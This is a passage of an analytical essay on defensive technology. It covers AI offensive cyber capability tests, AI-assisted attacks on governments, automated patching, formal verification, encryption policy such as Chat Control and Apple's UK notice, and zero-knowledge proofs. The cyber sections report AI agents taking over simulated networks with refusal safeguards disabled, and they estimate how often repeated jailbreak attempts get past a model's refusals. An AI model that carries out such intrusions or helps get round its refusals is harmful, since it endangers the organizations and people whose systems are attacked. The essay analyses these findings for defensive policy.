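Zomia comes closer to what Buterin wants, because its hills protected people from states rather than one state from another. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that many inhabitants of these highlands had ancestors who fled taxes, forced labor and military service in the valleys. They moved often and grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or carry away. Scott acknowledges that some hill peoples raided others for slaves, and he thinks the refuge largely disappeared after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones made the hills much easier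 to reach.

Scott's account also complicates Zomia as a precedent for defensive technology. Land was plentiful in the region and workers were scarce, so a valley ruler whose subjects ran away lost both his harvest and his army. The hills protected people who left, and the threat of leaving gave some bargaining power to those who stayed. That threat might not work against a ruler who didn't need workers and was happy to see them go.

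Castles are the clearest case against a general link between defense and liberty. According to a history of war quoted by Jervis, European fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them from the twelfth to the late thirteenth century. A strong castle let a baron defy both his king and his peasants. Firearms weakened the old fortresses from the end of the fifteenth century. Jervis notes that states tend to crush their feudal barons when conquest is easy. Crushing a baron could free peasants from a local tyrant, but it also removed one of the few people able to resist the king.

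In his 2024 interview, Buterin also contrasts island powers, which he thinks are more open and democratic, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. Britain fits this pattern at home, though its navy helped it rule an empire. Japan fits it badly, since the Tokugawa shoguns governed for more than 250 years, imposed a strict social order, and for most of that time barred their subjects from traveling overseas.

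External danger can push governments toward democracy, as when rulers who needed mass armies had to bargain with the people who served in them. A country protected by mountains or the sea needs fewer soldiers, so its government may have less reason to bargain. Strong external defenses can therefore make a government less afraid of attack but also less dependent on its people. The historical examples are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show which effect is usually stronger.

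A more reliable way to judge a defensive technology is to ask whom it protects and from whom. Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that any balance between attack and defense depends on who is fighting and what they want. North Korea's mountains and nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. This protects its government from foreign armies but leaves its citizens with little hope of outside help.

Buterin describes how the Russian authorities sometimes let a protest take place, then use cameras and facial recognition to work out who was there. Days or months later, the police knock on a protester's door at two in the morning. This surveillance gives the government an easy way to defend itself against an uprising, but it is also an attack on the protesters.

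Jervis's idea of passive security is one way to tell such tools apart. A country is passively secure when it is hard to harm but gains no power to threaten others. A country that is safe because it is stronger than its neighbors can also exploit them. This distinction fits Buterin's preference for air filters over camera networks, since only the network gives its owner power over other people.

Some of d/acc's own tools fall between these two cases. A network of air testers that warns a city about a virus could also show who was in which room, and a government might use that to identify people at opposition meetings. Buterin wants such networks to use differential privacy, which adds enough random error to published results that they reveal very little about any one person. The errors largely cancel out across thousands of readings, but they matter more in a small village, where health officials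 might have to accept a less accurate warning to protect privacy.

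## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders in computer security

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that better tools for finding software flaws help attackers first and defenders later. Computer security offers far more evidence than biology on whether AI follows this pattern, because researchers can build a copy of a company's network, let an AI model attack it, and count how often the model gets in. Defense is harder to measure, because a repair that prevents a break-in leaves no event to count. A repair also has no effect until somebody installs it.

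### How quickly AI learned to attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models, often before their release. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. The tasks are small exercises in finding and using weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

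AISI's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That raises the horizon's estimated yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its ability. The trend also has support beyond AISI's tasks, since Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of about 5 months from five sets of tasks.

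A real attack requires many steps in the right order, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

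### A network built to resist

In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company's safety framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Three months later, AISI published a test of something close to that. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It is much better protected than The Last Ones, with defenses including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate computer for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI told each model to gain control of the research computers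 and gave it no login details.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. These samples are small, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries, but they show a very large improvement between models released within the same year.

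The attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Someone with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a thousand similar networks for about $168,000. A company could also spend $168 attacking its own network before a criminal did, if it had access to the model and could fix the flaws it found.

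Several features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests. A mistake in the network's router let them start further inside than AISI intended, and one of Windows' protections for passwords was off. Most importantly, no security team was watching. An alert team would have time during a 15-hour run to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines.

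Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* gives some idea of how much a quick response might matter. When the company's automated defender closed connections and changed rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. But attackers still succeeded more than half the time in some cases, and Alias Robotics, which ran the test, sells security products.

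Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

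### Attacks outside the laboratory

AI has also taken part in attacks on real organizations. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, the European Commission detected an attack that forced it to shut down several applications temporarily. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program that automates much of an attack with a language model, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that in November, an AI-assisted attack disrupted Britain's welfare department, and Canada discovered a breach in its system for issuing export permits.

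These incidents are weaker evidence than the tests in one respect, because nobody knows how well the attackers would have done without AI. But they show what attackers find useful. The Canadian government said many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. An organization that had repaired every known flaw would have been a much harder target. For now, slow repairs may therefore be at least as serious a problem as AI's ability to invent new attacks.

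### Using AI to find and repair flaws

Defenders can use the same abilities to fix the flaws that attackers look for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra discovered and exploited several flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in mobile devices and widely used software. The makers of these products did not know about the flaws, and Irregular is reporting them privately so that the makers can fix them. A spy agency that found the same flaws could keep them secret and use them to break into people's phones.

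The best-known public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each system had to find them and write patches, small changes to the code that remove a flaw without breaking the program. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152.

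Developers have since used similar tools on working software. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that people had reviewed each one before submission. Review is sensible because a patch can introduce a new flaw while fixing another, or stop a program from doing something its users need. But it also limits how much AI can speed up repairs. If a volunteer who maintains a small project can check five patches a week and an AI system sends her 50, most of them will have to wait.

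Even so, defenders have some advantages in this work. A software company can use a model to check every change to a program before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen the program. The company also has the source code and the designers' notes, and can ask its engineers what a confusing part is supposed to do. An attacker studying a closed product usually has only the finished version. The difference is smaller for open-source programs because everyone can read the code.

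### The wait for a patch

A patch protects no one until the people who run the software install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many organizations had still not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread around the world. Hospitals in England canceled thousands of appointments as a result.

Delays of this length remain common. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 examined flaws in equipment at the edge of companies' networks, such as the gateways employees use to connect from home. Organizations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours, which many will find very difficult. A hospital has to check that an update won't disable a scanner, and a factory may be able to stop its machines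 only a few times a year.

Delays in installing updates become more dangerous when attackers work faster. A patch shows which part of a program has changed, which can help attackers work out what was wrong. Suppose an organization installs updates 30 days after their release, and attackers need 14 days to turn a patch into an attack. The organization is then vulnerable to that attack for 16 days. If AI reduces the attackers' work to one day, the organization is vulnerable for 29 days, even if the software company used AI to write the patch within an hour, because installation, the slowest part of the defense, still takes 30 days.

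Automatic updates are the obvious remedy and already protect many phones and browsers, but they require people to trust whoever sends them. A company that can install a repair on a billion phones overnight can also install something harmful, either by its own choice or because a government orders it to. Publishing the code and letting outsiders confirm that each update matches it would reduce this risk without requiring everyone to check the updates.

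Some equipment never receives patches. Industrial controllers can stay in use for decades, and makers of cheap phones often stop sending updates after a few years. The NCSC advises organizations to take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and to assume until then that attackers may already be inside. A company might be able to put its old machines on a separate network, but a person who can't afford a new phone has no equally good option. The people with the least money may therefore keep using the most vulnerable devices, even if AI makes new ones very secure.

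### What a proof can guarantee

Vitalik Buterin wants developers to defend software by using formal verification, as well as by finding flaws faster. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, rather than only the examples chosen for a test.

A very small program shows how this works. It handles a withdrawal from a bank account:

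```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        return balance - amount
    else:
        return balance
```

Suppose the specification requires that an account starting at zero or more never end below zero. The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, subtracting it leaves zero or more. If the amount is larger, the program leaves the balance unchanged, so it's still zero or more. Those are the only possible cases, so the program meets its specification for every whole number entered.

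The program would also let a customer steal from the bank. If her balance is $100 and she asks to withdraw −$50, the program checks that −50 is less than 100 and calculates 100 − (−50), which gives her $150. The proof is still correct, because $150 is not below zero and the specification doesn't forbid withdrawals that add money.

A better specification would require an amount between zero and the balance to reduce the balance by exactly that amount, and any other amount to leave it unchanged. The program above doesn't meet this specification, and an attempt to prove that it does would fail on negative amounts. The proof would succeed once the programmer added a check that the amount is at least zero. The new specification still doesn't restrict who may withdraw money, so a thief with the customer's password could empty the account without violating it.

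Proofs of this kind used to take a huge amount of work. Researchers in Australia announced in 2009 that they had verified seL4, the core of a small operating system. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a large operating system of roughly 30 million lines would take at least 60,000 person-years. Developers therefore mostly reserved formal verification for small, critical parts of a system.

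### Buterin's bet on verified software

In September 2026, Buterin argued that AI could remove this obstacle. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he reasons that an AI able to prove results as difficult as Fermat's Last Theorem could also prove that a complicated program is secure. He wants developers to verify whole programs, and eventually operating systems and hardware. He was responding to a prediction that AI would undermine Bitcoin's security, and noted that almost 90% of his wealth was still in cryptocurrency.

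The best part of this argument is that people don't have to trust the AI that writes the proof. A small, separate program can check every step, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing who solved it. A valid proof doesn't become weaker as attackers become more capable. It also lets a defender rule out an entire type of flaw at once, including flaws nobody thought to look for, instead of hunting for them one by one as in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws.

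But it is easier to define what has to be proved in mathematics than in computer security. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on a single line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A definition of security for a messaging program has to cover forged messages, stolen keys, a compromised server and much else. Buterin acknowledges that such a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. AI could help write the definition and search for gaps in it, but somebody still has to decide what the program's users need. If an AI system wrote both the definition and the proof, a person who checked only the proof might greatly overestimate how secure the program is.

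A theft in October 2026 shows how much a specification would need to include. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and analysts blamed North Korea. *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026), a Korea Times wire report, quotes the exchange's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, as saying that the attack involved a compromised laptop. The hackers manipulated a system for approving transactions to move money without going through the normal controls. Teng did not attribute this to AI, so the theft is not evidence of what AI attackers can do.

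A proof about the wallet software alone might not have prevented the theft, because the software could have followed its rules and still accepted a false approval. Verifying the approval system and the laptop's software as well, as Buterin proposes, would have covered more of the attack, but only helped if the specification could distinguish real approvals from false ones. If a criminal tricks or threatens an employee into approving a payment, every program may still work as designed.

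AI can't prove that a flawed existing program is secure, so it first has to repair or rewrite the program, and people then have to install the new version. A proof also usually assumes that the processor works correctly and that nobody can break the encryption the program uses.

Buterin's claim is therefore most plausible for new software whose job people can describe precisely, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or the part of a phone that keeps one app from reading another's data. Defenders could gain a lasting advantage there. The claim is much less convincing for the next few years, when organizations will still run old software and attackers will already have very capable AI. Buterin accepts much of this, since he says developers must change how they build software, but he assumes they will change quickly enough.

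### Who gets the strongest defensive tools

Defenders can benefit from AI only if they have access to it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected partners working on defense, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders would have a head start before criminals get similar tools (Airbus Protect, 2026). The head start may be short, since Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to arrive during 2027.

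This kind of restriction works best for software that many people share. If a selected company uses the model to repair a popular browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who never had access to the model. It works less well for mistakes in how one organization set up its own network, because nobody else will find and fix them. A small town's water company, for example, may need to test its own systems with a model that attackers could soon obtain.

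OpenAI made Astra more widely available but trained it to refuse dangerous requests. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. But repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to spot, and OpenAI monitors users for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

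In October 2026, Buterin praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. iProUP reports that he considers it far less harmful to restrict AI by use than by user. He fears a world of identity checks and intrusive monitoring, in which a person's nationality and credentials determine which models they may use. He also says the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive.

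Part of the debate concerns how dangerous open-weight models already are. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave each model 41 known flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages, and scored how far the model got in turning each flaw into a working attack. The evaluators also used The Last Ones.

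| Measure | GLM-5.2, an older Chinese open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2%, as reported by iProUP |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind but completed The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts. This means it could attack a small, poorly defended network if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying during the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it much more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long tasks, although it produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set. These evaluations tested K3, so they don't show how much Moonshot's choice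 of training data weakened Kimi 3.1.

Leaving a skill out of training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who tricks the model still can't make it use a skill it never learned. But anyone with the weights of an open model can train it further, and a model that is very good at programming may learn hacking quickly. Leaving the skill out may therefore only delay misuse, but a delay is roughly what Buterin hopes for.

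A stronger objection is that attackers and defenders often need the same help. A water company's engineer might routinely ask a model to find weaknesses in the company's pump controls, but the same request from a stranger would be alarming. Refusing both makes the model less useful for defense, and helping only the engineer requires some information about who is asking. Some uses are easier to separate, since a developer can usually repair a flaw without a polished attack that takes full control of a stranger's computer. An AI company could therefore restrict help with building such attacks while hindering defenders less.

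AI companies could also base access on what people control instead of who they are. Website owners already prove control of their sites to get security certificates, for example by placing a particular file on the site. An AI company could ask for similar proof before letting its model attack a site, without asking for the owner's passport. This would suit websites and company networks better than phones or shared software, because the owner of one copy could use it to find a flaw that all the other copies share.

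According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defense against OpenAI's agents. The company's experience suggests why defenders may want a model that nobody else can withdraw or restrict. A journalist who suspects her government has broken into her phone may have an even stronger reason to want one. If access to the best tools depends on government approval, the agency spying on her could have them while she does not. She would still benefit from updates that other people's AI had helped write, but she would have to rely on those people to look for the flaw the agency was using.

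## Encryption and verifiable computation against surveillance

Repairs and proofs can protect the journalist's own phone, but she also sends messages, stores files and asks an AI questions through other people's computers. Encryption and related tools limit what the owners of those computers can learn, though each tool hides only some information from some people. A government that cannot break a tool may still be able to order a company to change it.

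### How two phones agree on a secret

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the service that carries it cannot. The two phones need a shared key, which they can create using remainders even though everything they send each other passes through the service. Suppose both phones calculate with powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Amina's phone picks the secret number 7, calculates 2⁷ = 128 and sends the remainder, 13. Ben's phone picks the secret number 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. Amina's phone then raises 16 to the power of 7, Ben's raises 13 to the power of 4, and both get a remainder of 18, which they use as the key.

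The service sees 13 and 16, but neither secret. With numbers this small, it could try every power of 2 until one left a remainder of 13. Real apps choose from roughly 10⁷⁷ possible secrets, and nobody knows how to find the right one in a useful amount of time with an ordinary computer. A court can therefore order the service to hand over everything it has and still get only scrambled text.

A dishonest messaging service could send a user its own public encryption key instead of the recipient's, then read each message before passing it on. Signal and WhatsApp let two people compare codes to detect this, though few do. Some services also publish a log of everyone's public keys so that phones can check them automatically.

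### What encryption leaves exposed

A messaging service has to know where to deliver a message even if it can't read it. The recipient's address is part of the message's metadata, which is information other than its content, such as who sent it and when. If a warehouse worker writes to a union organizer for the first time and then to 40 colleagues the same evening, a manager with access to the metadata can guess what the messages are about.

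Messaging services differ in how much metadata they keep. When American prosecutors demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, it could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Some laws push services to keep more. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Indian rules require large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message if a court or authorized official orders it in a serious case. The service doesn't have to reveal what the message said.

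The Tor network hides some metadata by passing traffic through three volunteers' computers, so that no single one knows both who is connecting and to what. Someone who can watch both ends of a connection may still link them by timing. Using encryption can itself attract attention. At Devcon 8, Virani met a researcher whose "Garfield-Naruto Encoder" disguises a secret message as low-quality AI output.

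Encryption also doesn't protect a message once it is on the screen. Spyware can read whatever the phone's owner can, and so can a border guard who makes her unlock it. Other people in the conversation can also expose the messages. In March 2025, the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where officials were discussing an attack in Yemen, and the journalist received the plans even though the encryption worked.

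### Chat Control in late 2026

The European Union has been negotiating a law against child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, since May 2022. The European Commission's original proposal would have let authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. In October 2025, Denmark, which then led the negotiations for the member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

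Much of the dispute now concerns voluntary scanning, where a company chooses to search its users' messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do this. They need an exemption from EU privacy rules, and a temporary exemption lapsed in April 2026. Parliament let it return in July, although more members voted against it than for it. Rejection needed an absolute majority of 361 votes, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension, but the Bigger Fight Over Encrypted Messages*.

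The revived exemption lasts until April 3, 2028, and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, it also rules out checking them on the user's phone before encryption, which the old exemption allowed. France agreed reluctantly. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), it called the wording of the exclusion very broad and asked that the permanent law be treated separately.

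Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, but that agreement soon looked uncertain. On December 2, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which was then leading the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Negotiators planned to finish on December 8, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

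Parliament and the member states also disagreed about whose messages companies may search. Parliament wanted to allow searches only of particular users, with a judge's approval, and only for images that investigators had already identified. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known and new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the member states were apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators.

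More than 600 researchers from 34 countries supported Parliament's position in an open letter. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they wrote that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with error rates below a few percent. Suppose people send 100 million pictures a day on a large service, and 1,000 of them show abuse. Even a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about a million innocent pictures along with 900 illegal ones. The interim rules require a person to confirm each case before the company reports it. At ten seconds a picture, that would take about 350 full-time reviewers, who would mostly be looking at strangers' private photographs.

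Matching known images produces far fewer false alarms. Software reduces each picture to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers this method effective and respectful of privacy. It also told TechRadar that limiting searches to individual suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the abuse. The researchers reply that this matching is easier to defeat than companies claim. Someone can alter an illegal picture to avoid a match, or an innocent one to trigger a match.

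### The case against scanning on the phone

Client-side scanning checks a message on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. This leaves the encryption intact, as its supporters say, but a scanner that reports matches still reveals something about the message to a third party. That defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption, which is to let only the two people in a conversation learn what is in it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and describes the technique as bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

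Users also can't tell what the scanner is looking for. The list of fingerprints has to be secret in practice, because publishing it would help offenders test their pictures. A government could therefore add the fingerprint of a banned poster, and the scanner would find everyone who had shared it without any change to the app. Client-side scanning shares this weakness with the national camera network that worries Buterin.

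Both sides can cite Apple's experience. In August 2021, the company announced a system that would check photos on the phone before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted an early version of the fingerprinting software and made two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple said the final version would include a second check on its servers, which would have caught many such tricks, but it abandoned the plan the following year.

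A phone can also detect harmful images without reporting them to anyone. Apple's phones, for example, can blur nude images in a child's messages and offer the child help without telling Apple. This respects end-to-end encryption because only the child gets the warning. It would help teenagers more than it would help police find adults who collect abusive images, so it can serve only part of the EU proposal's purpose.

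### Apple's backups in Britain

Britain has targeted stored data rather than messages in transit. Its Investigatory Powers Act lets the government give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to supply data that the authorities may lawfully obtain. In January 2025, the government reportedly demanded that Apple provide access to encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. After American objections, it issued a second notice in September 2025 that covered only British users, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*.

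Apple responded to the first demand in February 2025 by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups end to end, from new British users. Without it, Apple holds the keys to their backups, photos and notes and can hand over the contents when the law requires. Saved passwords, health data and messages on Apple's iMessage service remain end-to-end encrypted, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access*.

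That list makes iMessage sound safer than it is. An ordinary iCloud backup can contain either the messages or the key that unlocks them, so a message that nobody could read in transit may be readable in storage. A user who turns off her own backup still depends on everyone she writes to doing the same.

The government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, arguing that confirming it would damage national security. On November 19, Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled that the notice's existence may be confirmed, though some details stay secret, according to Crane (2026) in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. The ruling does not cancel the notice or restore the missing protection. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm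 Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will, and there is no sign that it has, but British customers still lost the protection. A large company with shops, staff and sales in a country is easy to pressure. Signal has less to lose and has said it would leave a market rather than weaken its encryption. Leaving would keep its promise to users elsewhere, but people in that country would have to find another way to get the app.

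### Proving a fact without revealing it

Encryption is little help when someone has to show part of what they are hiding. They can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms one fact and keeps the rest hidden. The mathematician Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest in 1989, using the same kind of arithmetic that lets two phones agree on an encryption key.

Amina's public number is 13, and she wants to prove to Ben that she knows the secret behind it, which is 7. When powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1. (This means 2 has order 11.) Calculations with secrets therefore use remainders after dividing by 11.

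| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amina picks a fresh random number, the nonce | | 3 |
| She sends Ben a commitment to it | 2³ | 8 |
| Ben picks a random challenge | | 5 |
| Amina sends a response | 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, remainder after dividing by 11 | 5 |
| Ben uses the response | 2⁵ = 32, remainder after dividing by 23 | 9 |
| Ben uses the commitment, challenge and public number | 8 × 13⁵, remainder after dividing by 23 | 9 |

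Ben never learns the 3 or the 7, but the last two results match because 2 raised to (3 + 5 × 7) equals 2³ × (2⁷)⁵.

An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge, but she would have to guess which one Ben would pick. With 11 possible challenges, she would succeed about 9% of the time. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess has almost no chance of being right.

Only someone who knows the secret can answer two different challenges to the same commitment. If Ben had asked 6 instead of 5, Amina would have calculated 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as her secret, 7, when counting in elevens. She must therefore never use a nonce twice. Sony reused a nonce in a related method for signing PlayStation 3 software, and hackers announced in 2010 that they could calculate Sony's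 private key.

Ben also learns nothing he could not have made up. He could choose the challenge 5 and the response 5 first, then find a commitment that passes the check. Since 13⁵ leaves a remainder of 4, he needs a number that leaves 9 when multiplied by 4, and 8 does. This would give him the same record without Amina's help. The real exchange convinces him only because she had to commit before she saw the challenge.

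### Showing an ID without handing it over

Newer zero-knowledge systems can prove much more complicated statements, such as that a person holds a document with a valid government signature and is over 18. The Aadhaar discount at Devcon 8 used a similar proof, through an app called Self. Virani reports that the same method can prove a person's nationality, age, name or gender separately.

The proof hides the document from the conference, but the state still controls the document. The Unique Identification Authority of India decides who gets an Aadhaar and can deactivate one. Anyone it wrongly refuses has no ID from which to generate a proof. The signature on an ID also stays mathematically valid after the ID is deactivated. The organizers can accept old signatures and risk admitting people whose IDs are no longer good, or check a current list, which means relying on the agency again.

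A discount also needs a way to stop a visitor from claiming it twice. An app can calculate a tag from the visitor's ID and the name of the event, so that the tag stays the same throughout one event but changes for the next. If the agency has all the information used in the calculation, it could work out everyone's tag and discover who attended. Adding a secret stored on the visitor's phone would prevent this, but a visitor who replaced the phone might then be able to claim again.

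In a 2025 essay on digital identity, Buterin warned that if every website demands proof that a user is a unique person, people can no longer keep separate accounts for separate parts of their lives, and a government could force them to reveal their only account. Private proofs could make the problem worse, because websites that would hesitate to ask for a passport might readily ask for something so painless. He would prefer several kinds of identity from different issuers.

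### Asking a remote AI a private question

Ordinary encryption protects a question on its way to an AI company, but the company has to read the question to answer it. A person can avoid this by running a model on her own device, if the device is powerful enough. Otherwise, she has three ways to rely less on the company that runs the computers.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. Before the user's phone sends anything, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program it's running. The phone checks that the fingerprint matches a program that outsiders have inspected, then encrypts the user's question so that only the sealed area can open it. Apple and WhatsApp both use such hardware for some AI features. The hardware is fast enough for everyday use. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured language models on Nvidia's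 H100 chip and found that the protection usually slowed them by less than 7% and barely slowed large models.

The user has to trust the chip's maker, whose keys authenticate the signature, and anyone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such access can be used to defeat these protections, in some cases with inexpensive equipment, and chip makers generally don't promise to prevent such attacks. The risk comes less from burglars, who would have to get into a guarded data center, than from the company that owns the building or a government that can send officers there.

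Verifiable computation lets a user check that a remote computer ran the program it claims to have run. One form, a zero-knowledge proof of inference, shows that a company ran the model it promised, without revealing the model's weights. It could expose a company that charged for its best model and secretly used a cheaper one. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, while the pass alone takes less than a second on a similar chip. At $2 an hour for the chip, the proof adds about 50 cents to work that costs a small fraction of a cent. The proof also does not hide the user's question from the company, which has to see the question to produce the proof.

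Fully homomorphic encryption does hide the question, because the company's computer works on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer. A toy version of a 2010 scheme shows how this is possible. The user picks a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, she adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. The first 1 could become 1 + 4 + 303 = 308, and a second 1 could become 1 + 2 + 505 = 508. She decrypts by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

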